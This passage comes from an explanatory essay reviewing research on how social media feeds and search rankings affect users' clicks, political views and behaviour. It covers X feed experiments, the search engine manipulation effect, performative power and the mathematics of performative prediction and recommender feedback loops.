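### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people lose an algorithmic feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people gain one. In 2023 X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and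 3,759 the algorithmic one.

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. About 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. About 41% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on these views, even though three times as many people took part in that comparison. Neither switch affected affective polarisation or which party people supported.

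Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people may follow accounts they see in the algorithmic feed, and then keep seeing those accounts' posts after they turn the algorithm off. Some of their evidence supports this. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account at the end of the experiment, against 8.0% of those who did not switch. The researchers also worked out what each person's chronological feed would contain after the experiment, and the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points larger for those who had switched to the algorithm. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

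If this explanation is right, the algorithm has a lasting effect on the social graph, much as friend suggestions did on other sites. It would also help to explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook and Instagram, where people had already chosen friends and accounts to follow while using algorithmic feeds.

But the experiment doesn't prove this. Gauthier and colleagues did not randomly choose whom people followed, and they had these data for only 2,387 participants. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers inferred from two different groups that its effects persist. The people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were older and more educated on average, and used X more for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but differences the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger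 desire for control, might still explain part of it.

The results also fit Pariser's argument less well than they first appear to. The algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for Republicans and independents, but also for Democrats, for whom it rose from 5.4% to 9.3%. Democrats therefore saw more of the other side, but their views hardly changed. The shift in views seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. A ranking system can evidently affect political opinions by favouring one side in everybody's feed, without putting each user in a separate bubble. These effects were measured on X in the summer of 2023 and might differ under another owner or algorithm.

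### What a trial on single users can miss

Most of these experiments lasted between half an hour and three months, and the longest lasted six months. Suppose a feed moves a user's attitudes by 0.005 standard deviations a month and the changes add up. After three months the total is 0.015, too small for even Nyhan and colleagues to detect. After five years it is 0.3, ten times the effect that Stray and colleagues found. If half of the accumulated change instead fades each month, the total never rises above 0.01, however long the person uses the site. A three-month trial would not detect the change in either case.

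Adults who join an experiment have also usually had personalised feeds for years. Any effect on their attitudes in that time would be present in both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal it. Nyhan and colleagues tested for one possible sign of such an effect, whether new and long-standing Facebook users responded differently to the experiment, and did not find a difference. This is slight evidence against a large cumulative effect, although nearly everyone in the study had joined Facebook well before it began.

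The trials also do not measure effects that reach everyone at once. A politician who learns that angry posts spread further may write more of them, and newspapers may change their headlines for the same reason. Everyone then reads angrier material, including people in the control group and people who never use the site. A trial that changes a few thousand feeds does not change these incentives. Stray and colleagues expect that their algorithms would reduce polarisation more if whole platforms adopted them, because writers would adapt and friends would influence each other. They did not test this, and the effect could also be smaller, since writers who benefit from hostility might learn to get around the new ranking.

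*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) tries to estimate one such collective effect by modelling how an online debate would look if every user had a chronological feed. People would engage less on average, but they would spread their attention more evenly over the political leaders whose posts they already shared, and the debate as a whole would be less segregated. Surveys of individual users would miss this. The results are calculated from existing behaviour rather than observed in a trial, and the analysis measures who engages with whom, not what they believe.

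When a platform makes a change for everybody, researchers can study its effects but have no control group. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) instead uses data from before a change in Facebook's ranking to predict what feeds would have contained without it, for up to four years afterwards. The longer the period, the more the result depends on the prediction, because elections, wars and changes in the user base also affect what people post. Other experiments go beyond changing the feed and pay people to leave a platform altogether. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. But people who leave also lose their friends' posts and gain free time, so the result doesn't show what the algorithm contributed.

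The trials rule out the once common claim that changing the mix of sources in a feed for a few months will noticeably change most users' politics. They cannot detect slow or collective effects, so their results are not evidence for or against such effects. The claim that feeds have polarised whole countries needs separate evidence, such as a difference between places that got personalised feeds at different times for unrelated reasons.

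### A feed without profiling

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each of their recommender systems that does not use profiling. Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. The alternative could be, for example, a chronological feed or a list of the most viewed posts.

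Little public information is available about how many Europeans use the option. The closest figure comes from Gauthier and colleagues' American participants, 24% of whom were using X's chronological feed before the experiment. The algorithmic feed was the default, so these people had chosen to switch. All the participants used X at least several times a month, and the share may be lower among people who use X less often.

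The experiments suggest that the choice will have little effect on the political views of people who have used an algorithmic feed for years. If newly followed accounts explain the asymmetry on X, the choice should matter more to people who choose the alternative on the day they open an account, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow.

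## What the order of search results does to clicks and beliefs, from 2014

Google Flu Trends used search queries to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. It was designed to match the official figures of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which usually came out about two weeks late, but in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached more than double those figures. The service relied on the idea that queries are good evidence of what is happening in people's lives. They might seem to be better evidence than activity on a feed, because people tell a search engine what they want, while a feed chooses posts for them without being asked.

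David Lazer and three colleagues examined the failure in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). They found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011, and suggested two main causes. First, Google had looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched only 1,152 data points, so some terms probably fitted by chance, or because people search for them in winter. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. In June 2011 it announced that it was suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough".

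Suppose 100 people with flu search for a flu treatment, while 1,000 people with colds search for "cough". If the search engine suggests flu treatments to the second group and one in ten accepts, the number of searches for flu treatments doubles to 200. An estimate of flu cases based on those searches also doubles, although nobody else has caught flu.

The evidence that this happened is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 search terms it used. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the errors in the estimates. Alarming news coverage may also have contributed, but it could hardly explain two years of overestimates. The search suggestions fit the timing better than the diagnoses, which Google announced six months after the run of high estimates started and which therefore cannot explain how the problem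 began.

Google had changed the search behaviour it was using as data without changing the illness. Doctors kept counting patients regardless of what anyone typed, and their counts revealed the error. Dyson's claim does not allow for this kind of independent check. The queries were still useful, because combining them with older CDC figures gave better estimates than either source alone.

### Why people click on the first result

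Clicks are harder to check than flu estimates because no agency publishes official figures on which page is best. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in a study of search and voting, cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine. The first result received 32.5% of the clicks and the second 17.6%, but the first may have been better in most cases. The last result on the first page received 140% more clicks than the first result on the second page. Those two results are adjacent in the ranking and probably differ little in quality, so the page break likely explains most of the gap.

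Position bias has at least two possible causes. People may never look at the lower results, or they may look at them but assume the search engine has put the best one first. To separate the two, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked people's eye movements as they used Google, in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*. Some people saw the normal results, some saw the top two swapped, and others saw the first ten in reverse order. Most people looked at both of the top two results but still tended to click the upper one after the swap. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007) concluded in *In Google We Trust* that people relied on Google's ranking even when the descriptions of the pages suggested that a lower result was more relevant. This trust had limits, since people who saw the reversed list looked further down and clicked lower results more often.

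Trusting the order can be sensible. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) models a person who must spend effort to inspect each result. That person's best strategy is to read from the top and stop when looking further no longer seems worth the effort. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 study from Epstein's laboratory, attributes the trust to habit instead. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is nearly always right. People then extend the same trust to questions with no single right answer, such as which brand of guitar is best. If so, a search engine could rank guitars badly for a long time without losing people's trust, because it would keep answering their simple questions correctly.

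### How to measure a platform's power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a general measure of how much a platform can influence its users. Performative power is the largest average change in behaviour that the platform could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = max over f of (1/N) × Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

N is the number of users, z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the platform switched to algorithm f. dist measures the difference between these behaviors, and E is the average over chance variation. The maximum is taken over all the algorithms the platform could adopt at that moment, or a subset the researcher chooses.

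Suppose a video site has three users, who watch 2, 5 and 1 hours of cooking videos a week. The site could switch to only two other algorithms. With the first, they would watch 3, 5 and 1 hours, an average change of 20 minutes. With the second, they would watch 0, 6 and 4 hours, which are changes of 2, 1 and 3 hours, or 2 hours on average. The site's performative power over cooking videos is the larger average, 2 hours a week. The second algorithm would raise total viewing only from 8 to 10 hours, because the first user's decrease cancels part of the others' increase. A researcher who saw only the totals would calculate an average change of 40 minutes, a third of the true figure.

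A researcher can estimate performative power without defining the platform's market or knowing what the company is trying to achieve. Hardt and colleagues proved that a company with little performative power gains little by trying to steer its users instead of just predicting what they will do. A company with a lot of it can profit by making people's behaviour more predictable or more lucrative. They also point out that power is not the same as harm. For example, a search engine that moves a fraudulent shop from first place to tenth is using its power to protect people.

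A platform can swap two items, so the effect of a swap gives a minimum value for its performative power. Hardt and colleagues took an example from an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per showing. That is 21% of the second slot's average, but only about one extra click per 200 showings.

### Rearranging Google's results

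In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied the measure to Google without needing the company's cooperation. They wrote a Chrome extension that took about 40 milliseconds to rearrange search results, before the user could see them. For each new query, the extension chose at random among the normal page and six altered versions. Some versions swapped two of the top three results, and others hid the ads or the shopping box, a panel of products that Google shows with some searches. If a user repeated a query, the extension showed the same version again.

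From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people used the extension in their everyday searches. It recorded about 57,000 clicks. The researchers removed each person's first four days and any pages the extension could not read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%.

| Searches | Change to the page | Fall in the top result's clicks |
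|---|---|---|
| All Google searches | Down one place | 44% |
| All Google searches | Down two places | Over 50% |
| Searches with a shopping box | Shopping box added | 23% |
| Searches with a shopping box | Ads and shopping box added | 44% |
| Searches with a shopping box | Down one place, shopping box added | 53% |
| Searches with a shopping box | Down one place, ads and shopping box added | 66% |

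(The paper's summary gives 42% for the first figure.) The extension could hide ads and boxes but not create them, so "added" means the researchers compared a page that had them with one where the extension had hidden them.

In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. But the result Google had ranked first received more clicks in that position than other results did when the extension moved them there. Google's ranking therefore reflected differences in relevance and also widened the resulting gap in clicks. This makes clicks a biased measure of which page is best, and engineers have developed methods to correct for the bias.

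Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on Google's performative power, for two reasons. Google could make much larger changes, such as moving a result to the second page or removing it. They also averaged the change in a result's clicks over many searches, so increases in some could cancel decreases in others, as in the cooking example. They kept their changes small partly because users might notice worse results. The European Commission had tried a similar experiment on Bing for its case against Google over shopping results, and had to stop after a week for this reason.

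The lower bound applies only to how people respond in the short term. If Google regularly put worse results first, people might learn to read further down or switch to another search engine, which would reduce Google's power. The experiment also provides little evidence about preferences, because it measured only clicks.

The researchers recruited participants personally or by email and describe them as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach rather than representative of the public. Each contributed more than 500 clicks on average, so the experiment measured these 85 people's habits much better than it measured how habits vary across the population. It did not record searches that ended without a click. The 66% figure is the least certain because only 3.2% of the recorded searches had a shopping box, which is about 1,460 searches, or roughly 200 for each version of the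 page. The effect of position is more certain because the European Commission reported a fall of similar size in Britain when a result dropped two places. The exact percentages may not hold for other people, but the effect is unlikely to disappear.

To show what this could mean for a business, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagined a website that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those while it is one of the top two results. They assumed the site would lose an average of about 53% of its clicks in those positions, less than the 66% they had measured for the top result. It would then lose about 30% of its visitors (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

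### Search results and undecided voters

Epstein and Robertson asked whether the order of results could also change people's opinions. In the largest of their American experiments, 2,100 people considered the 2010 Australian election, in which Julia Gillard had run against Tony Abbott. Epstein and Robertson chose a foreign election because they wanted voters who were truly undecided. The experiment had four steps:

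1. Participants read short biographies of the candidates and said which of them they would vote for.
2. They researched the candidates for up to 15 minutes on an imitation search engine, which offered 30 real web pages on five pages of results.
3. Everyone could read the same 30 pages, but in one of three orders, chosen at random. One order began with pages that favoured Gillard and ended with those that favoured Abbott, another did the reverse, and a third favoured neither. To hide the bias, the researchers swapped the third result with the 28th in the two biased lists.
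4. Participants said again how they would vote.

| Order of results | Gillard's share before searching | Gillard's share after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured Gillard | 45% | 70% |
| Favoured Abbott | 45% | 33% |
| Favoured neither | 48% | 54% |

This is a large effect, and more than nine in ten of the people who saw a biased order showed no sign of noticing. But the participants knew almost nothing about either candidate and had no stake in the result. Someone who reads several articles praising one unfamiliar politician and few praising the other can reasonably prefer the first. The lists were also probably more one-sided than ordinary search results. The experiment therefore shows that a search company could influence uninformed voters, but it isn't evidence that any company has done so.

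Epstein and Robertson summarised the effect as "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in the number of people who choose the favoured candidate. In the two groups with biased results, 701 people chose that candidate before searching and 961 afterwards, an increase of 37.1%. The paper also wrongly describes this figure as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. The net gain was 260 people out of 1,400, or about 19%.

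Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objected that the measure adds the shifts towards rival candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. This is only partly right, because the measure also adds up the candidates' original supporters, so the result is an average of their percentage gains, not a sum. But Zweig is right that the measure is easy to misread. With three candidates it can exceed 100%, so it is not a proportion of voters.

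The problem matters more in the fifth experiment, held during India's 2014 election. The 2,150 participants had not yet voted and knew the three main candidates well. The number choosing the favoured candidate rose by 10.6%, from 728 to 805, a net gain of less than 4% of the participants. Epstein and Robertson raised the figure to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, which was bound to make the effect look larger. Their widely quoted figure of 80% has a similar weakness. It comes from moderate Republicans in the American experiment, the most responsive of many overlapping groups, and Zweig notes that anyone who examines enough small groups will find an extreme result by chance.

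### Would it change an election?

Epstein and Robertson estimated the largest winning margin that biased results could overturn by multiplying three numbers: the share of voters who are online, the share of online voters who are undecided, and the vote manipulation power. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of them are undecided and the power is 25%, the margin is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2% of the vote. With the 10.6% power from India, the margin is about 0.8%.

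The formula assumes that every undecided voter with internet access will research the candidates on the biased search engine. Brookings' *Can Search Results Swing an Election?* objected that not all voters do. Those who do will also hear about the candidates from friends, television and the campaigns, which probably helps explain why the effect was so much smaller in India. If only half the undecided voters use the search engine, the margin falls to about 0.4%. Even that would have been enough in the Australian election, which Epstein and Robertson say was decided by 0.24%.

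They also acknowledged that the effect might be temporary, because participants answered the final questions straight after searching, but they expected repeated searches to strengthen it. A later study from Epstein's laboratory, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, reports that repeated exposure to similar bias can produce larger shifts. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (Wang and Liu, 2024), a separate study of 1,321 people, found that most changes of attitude came with the first of three queries. If each further search adds less, even hundreds of searches may not produce a very large effect.

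Epstein and Robertson suggested that a feedback loop could magnify the effect. A popular candidate's pages might rise in the results, win the candidate more supporters and then rise further. They built a mathematical model of this loop but called it "highly conjectural", and none of their experiments let votes or clicks change the ranking.

Later experiments, most of them from the same laboratory, have replicated the basic result. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) used the 2015 British election and found a 39.0% increase in votes for the favoured candidate. A warning that the ranking was biased cut this to 22.1%, and labels showing which candidate each result favoured cut it to 13.8%. The effect disappeared only when the results alternated between the candidates. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a 2022 study, found a 44.1% increase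 in a group that saw only ordinary search results.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all*, went beyond elections and asked 1,137 people about artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay. The increases were smaller, between 17.8% and 30.9%. The researchers had excluded anyone with strong opinions on the topic.

People with strong opinions may react differently. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), participants with a firm view on a debated topic used search results to learn more about it. Those who saw biased results tended to read more material that opposed their view, but they interacted less with the page, and 19% of users abandoned the search. A biased ranking may therefore most affect people who don't yet care much about the question.

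### The searcher's part

In Epstein's election experiments, the researchers chose the query, whereas in real life people write their own. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of how this affects beliefs. People tended to choose queries that reflected what they already believed. Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful might search for its risks, while someone who likes coffee searches for its benefits. These narrow queries returned narrow results, so people changed their minds less than they would have after a broader search.

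*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles, some after being encouraged to search online first. Searching to check the articles made people more likely to believe false ones. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources, which was more common when they searched for the article's own headline or web address. The researchers randomly assigned the encouragement but not the quality of the results, so the people who got poor results may also have differed in other ways.

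In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) compared what Google showed people with what they chose. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their search results and clicks around the 2018 and 2020 American elections. News from sources that matched their politics made up a larger share of their clicks than of their results, and so did news from unreliable sources. The researchers concluded that users' own choices were the main cause. The study is good evidence that Google's results were less partisan than users' choices, but it doesn't show how those users would have behaved with a different ranking. The results also depended partly on what participants had typed.

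Researchers have to change the results for the same query to find the platform's share of an effect, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did, and change the query on the same search engine to find the user's share. The two shares need not add up to 100%. Suppose a coffee drinker will reconsider only after seeing evidence on both sides. The drinker could type "caffeine health effects" instead of "caffeine benefits", or the search engine could return both sides for either query. Either change would be enough, so it makes no sense to ask whether the narrow query or the narrow results are more to blame. But changing the results may be easier. Leung and Urminsky found that prompting people to allow for their narrow searches did little, whereas search tools that returned broader results made people more willing to change their minds.

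## The mathematics of the feedback loop, from 2018

Each of the experiments on search results measured a single pass through the feedback loop. What happens over many passes is partly a mathematical question, and economists were debating a version of it long before search engines existed.

### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because a forecast from a trusted source changes what people do and therefore the outcome. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather. Morgenstern also saw that a forecaster with a monopoly would have more influence than one among several competitors, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of later work.

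Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a public forecast can still be correct. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year about elections, where a forecast may lead voters to join the expected winner or to rally to the underdog. Suppose a pollster forecasts that a candidate will get a share ŷ of the vote, and that the candidate then gets R(ŷ). The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. Such a forecast must exist if R is continuous, meaning that a slightly different forecast leads to a slightly different result:

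1. If the forecast is 0%, the result cannot be lower than the forecast.
2. If the forecast is 100%, the result cannot be higher than the forecast.
3. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the gap between result and forecast therefore goes from zero or more to zero or less. A continuous quantity cannot do this without being exactly zero somewhere.

For example, suppose a candidate would get 40% of the vote after a forecast of 0%, and each extra 10 points in the forecast would add 3 points to the result. A forecast of 50% would be wrong, because the candidate would get 55%, but a forecast of about 57% would come true.

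The argument fails if people's response to the forecast jumps. If all drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast says that at least half of them will use it, and all take it otherwise, then every forecast is wrong. Even where a correct forecast exists, the argument doesn't show how to find it, and there may be several. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

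### Retraining until the data agree

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the question in machine learning, in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*. The standard theory assumes that a model learns from a fixed source of data, but they let the source depend on the model. Their distribution map, D, takes a model's settings, θ, and gives D(θ), the distribution of data that appears once people are using that model.

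Suppose a music service predicts how interested a listener is in jazz, and measures interest by listening time. Left alone, the listener's interest is 1. The service gives jazz more prominence the higher its prediction, and this adds half the predicted interest to what it records:

recorded interest = 1 + θ/2

The service trains its first model on data from before it recommended anything, so the model predicts the original interest of 1. Once the model is running, the service records an interest of 1.5. It retrains, predicts 1.5 and records 1.75. Later predictions are 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. A prediction of 2 would add 1 to the original interest, so the service would record 2 and retraining would leave the prediction unchanged.

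Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. In their general definition, a stable model θ_S has the lowest average error on the data it produces itself:

θ_S = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with data z from D(θ_S)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of error. A stable model is therefore a fixed point of retraining, as Simon's correct forecast was a fixed point of R. Whether retraining reaches one depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. (The shift is an "earth mover's distance", the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other.) β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the data shift by one unit. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply error rises as the model moves away from the best one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining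 always converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The proof compares two models that are a distance d apart, each retrained on the data it produces. The two sets of data differ by at most εd. The slope of the loss is zero at the best model for one set, so the slope at that same model is at most βεd on the other set. Curvature makes the slope at least γr at a distance r from a set's best model, so the two retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If εβ/γ is less than 1, every round of retraining brings the models closer together, and retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

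If the service measures error by its square, β and γ are equal and the condition is simply that ε is below 1. In the jazz example ε is ½, and the distance to 2 halves each round. Other kinds of influence lead elsewhere:

| Effect of recommending jazz | Successive predictions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adds half the prediction | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
| Adds one and a half times the prediction | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | Grows without limit |
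| Subtracts half the prediction | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | Settles at 0.67 |
| Subtracts the whole prediction | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Never settles |

The case in the last row resembles drivers switching back and forth between a highway and its bypass. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that each of their assumptions is necessary. If the loss has no curvature, for instance, retraining can alternate forever between two extreme models, however weakly the model influences the data.

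The framework has two gaps that matter for search engines. First, it assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it. But links and friendships accumulate, so if Google switched its 2006 ranking software back on today, the software would not get the data of 2006. Later researchers have extended the theory to effects that build up over time. Second, the framework compares models only with each other. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework omits the case where nobody deploys a model, so it cannot define the effect of having one. To judge Dyson's claim, one would want to compare having a model with having none.

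### Learning and steering

A stable model is not always the one with the smallest error. Perdomo and colleagues define a performatively optimal model as the one with the lowest error once its effect on the data is included:

θ_O = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ), with data z from D(θ)

They illustrated the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe a video site. Suppose half its users are comedy fans and, without any recommendations, 70% of fans and 30% of the others would watch a certain comedy clip. The site's predictions for the two groups are symmetrical around 50%, and each prediction moves the share who watch further from 50% by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%. A prediction of 70% for fans thus raises the share of fans who watch from 70% to 75%.

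| Model | Prediction for fans | Fans who watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to behaviour before recommendations | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model has the smallest error even though it is wrong about the fans by 10 percentage points. It exaggerates the difference between fans and others, which makes each group's behaviour more uniform and therefore easier to predict.

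Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's success into two parts. If φ is the model now running, then

error of θ after deployment = error of θ on data from D(φ) + change in that error when the data shift to D(θ)

They call reducing the first part learning and reducing the second part steering. Suppose the site replaces the model that predicts 70% for fans with the one that predicts 90%. On current data, the new model's error is 0.21, worse than the old model's 0.19. Once the site deploys the new model, behaviour shifts and its error falls to 0.17, so the improvement over the old model comes entirely from steering.

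Ordinary retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced, so it does not search for the optimal model. The site would settle at 76.7%. To find the optimal model, it would have to know the distribution map or try out models and observe the results. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models must be close together when the influence is weak and the loss is suitably curved. This fits Hardt and others' result that a company benefits from steering only if it has performative power. But retraining can still do harm, as in the jazz example, where it doubled the listener's recorded interest without anyone trying to.

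### Why the logs cannot tell modelling from shaping

A rival music service might have listeners whose interest in jazz was 2 from the beginning and is unaffected by recommendations. It would predict 2 and record 2, as the original service does once it has settled at its fixed point. From then on, the two services' logs would be identical, even though the original service's recommendations produced half of the interest it measures. Any true interest a and influence b that satisfy a + 2b = 2 would give the same logs.

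Logs from the first few rounds would help, since the rival's figures never pass through 1, 1.5 and 1.75. But interest in jazz might have been growing for other reasons, and a company may have no records from before its recommendations began.

Each service can find the answer quickly with an experiment. It picks some listeners at random and ranks jazz for them as if the prediction were 1 instead of 2. Recorded interest falls to 1.5 at the original service but stays at 2 at the rival. The original service now has two equations, a + 2b = 2 and a + b = 1.5, so true interest (a) is 1 and influence (b) is ½.

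Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that if a system's prediction is a fixed function of the data it has about a person, no quantity of data can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the person's characteristics, because everyone with the same data gets the same prediction. Researchers can separate the two effects if the predictions vary randomly. Under some assumptions, they can also do so when the prediction jumps at a threshold, by using a regression discontinuity design, as Malik and Pfeffer did for Facebook's friend suggestions.

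They found a third solution that needs neither. Suppose a characteristic x directly affects people's behaviour only linearly, but the system's prediction also contains x². Any x² pattern in people's behaviour must then come from the predictions. Its weakness is that researchers have to assume this linear relationship. In tests on census income data with simulated effects, giving a model the old predictions as an extra input made its forecasts worse when none of the three solutions' conditions held, and improved them when one did. All three solutions require a record of the predictions.

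The stable point is the closest this mathematics comes to Dyson's claim that the model has become the thing it modelled. There, the model fits its data perfectly, so its owner would find no reason in the data to doubt it. But in the jazz example the original interest of 1 still exists, and the experiment recovers it.

That recovery works only if the extra interest disappears when the recommendations stop. If years of recommendations had given people a lasting taste for jazz, listeners in the experiment would stay near 2 and the service would appear to have had no influence. The trials of political feeds have the same limitation.

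### More alike, but no better served

The jazz example has one listener and one kind of music, but researchers have used simulations to study whole audiences. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user chose one item they had not chosen before. For the first ten rounds, the system showed the newest items at random. It then switched to a recommender, which it retrained in each of the remaining 90 rounds.

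Users picked the item with the highest n^(−0.8) × P, where n is its place in the list and P is the part of its usefulness to them that they can judge in advance. An item in tenth place therefore has to look more than six times as useful as the item in first place before anyone chooses it, which is a strong position bias.

To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar. They divided the number of items that both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. If two people each chose ten items and five were the same, the result is 5/15, or a third. They then subtracted the figure for an ideal recommender based on everyone's true tastes, since people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items.

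When each recommender was trained only once, users became slightly too alike and then recovered. With retraining in every round, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. This excess similarity grew over time without a matching gain in usefulness. Users who benefited less from the system also tended to be more like the users they were paired with.

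Tastes in this simulation never change, so it shows that behaviour can converge without a change in preferences, but it cannot show a recommender shaping them. The lack of any gain in usefulness is partly due to another assumption, that users can judge about 98% of an item's value before choosing it. A recommender therefore adds almost nothing to what they know and affects them mainly through the order of the list. It might be more useful to people who know little about what is on offer.

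The result about similar users also turned out to be fragile. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to replicate it and at first assumed that the pairs were users with similar true tastes. This changed one line in hundreds of lines of code, but it reversed the conclusion for two of the main methods, which now made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. Using Chaney and colleagues' pairing restored the original result. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since *T-RECS* (2021), which describes the replication software, reports 400 trials for each recommender, compared with ten in the original study.

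The original measure is reasonable, but it compares users whom the recommender classifies as similar. Those users get similar lists, so some extra overlap is built in. Chaney and colleagues also compared users paired at random, and found that every recommender except the random one made them too alike. A simple popularity ranking had the largest effect. This finding is stronger because it does not depend on which users the algorithm classifies as similar.

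### When interests run to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, made the opposite assumption, that exposure changes what people want. They followed one user's interest in each item. In the simplest version, interest changes each time the system shows the item:

new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b

In the jazz example, k = −½ and b = 1, and interest settles at 2. In general, interest settles if k is between −2 and 0. If k is above 0, each showing adds more than the last, and interest usually grows exponentially. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, for example, an interest of 1 passes 100 within 50 showings. So whether people end up at extremes depends on whether they get tired of things, which can't be worked out from the mathematics.

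In a more realistic version, interest changes partly by chance. Jiang and colleagues proved that it runs to an extreme and stays there if each showing can change it only by a limited amount, and if high interest tends to rise and low interest tends to fall by at least some minimum amount.

The simulation showed a user five items at a time out of 100. Clicking on an item changed the user's interest in it by a small fixed amount, and ignoring it changed the interest by the same amount in the other direction. The simulation compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. Interests moved to extremes fastest with a recommender that always showed the items whose appeal could grow most quickly, then with one that knew the user's current interests exactly. Two standard methods that learn from clicks and keep trying uncertain items were slower, and random choice was slowest, so in this model a more accurate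 recommender does more harm. All except random choice soon narrowed to about five items.

In their simulation, Jiang and colleagues drew the size of each item's change in interest at random from a range centred on zero, so for about half the items a click lowered interest. Under this rule, interest in those items tends to drift back towards the middle, so their statement that interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity cannot be right.

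The simulated user's interest in an item also changes only when the system shows that item, so it never fades in the meantime, and neither friends nor other items affect it. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that treating users and items as independent conflicts with collaborative filtering, which relies on overlaps between users' choices. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and the fact that nobody can observe interests directly.

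Chaney and colleagues measured overlap between users, while Jiang and colleagues measured change within one user, so their results neither confirm nor contradict each other. Winecoff and colleagues cite another simulation, by Aridor and others, in which recommendations kept each person's choices from narrowing but made different people's choices more alike. This is the same pattern as the diversity paradox in music and shopping.

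### Two ways to correct the data

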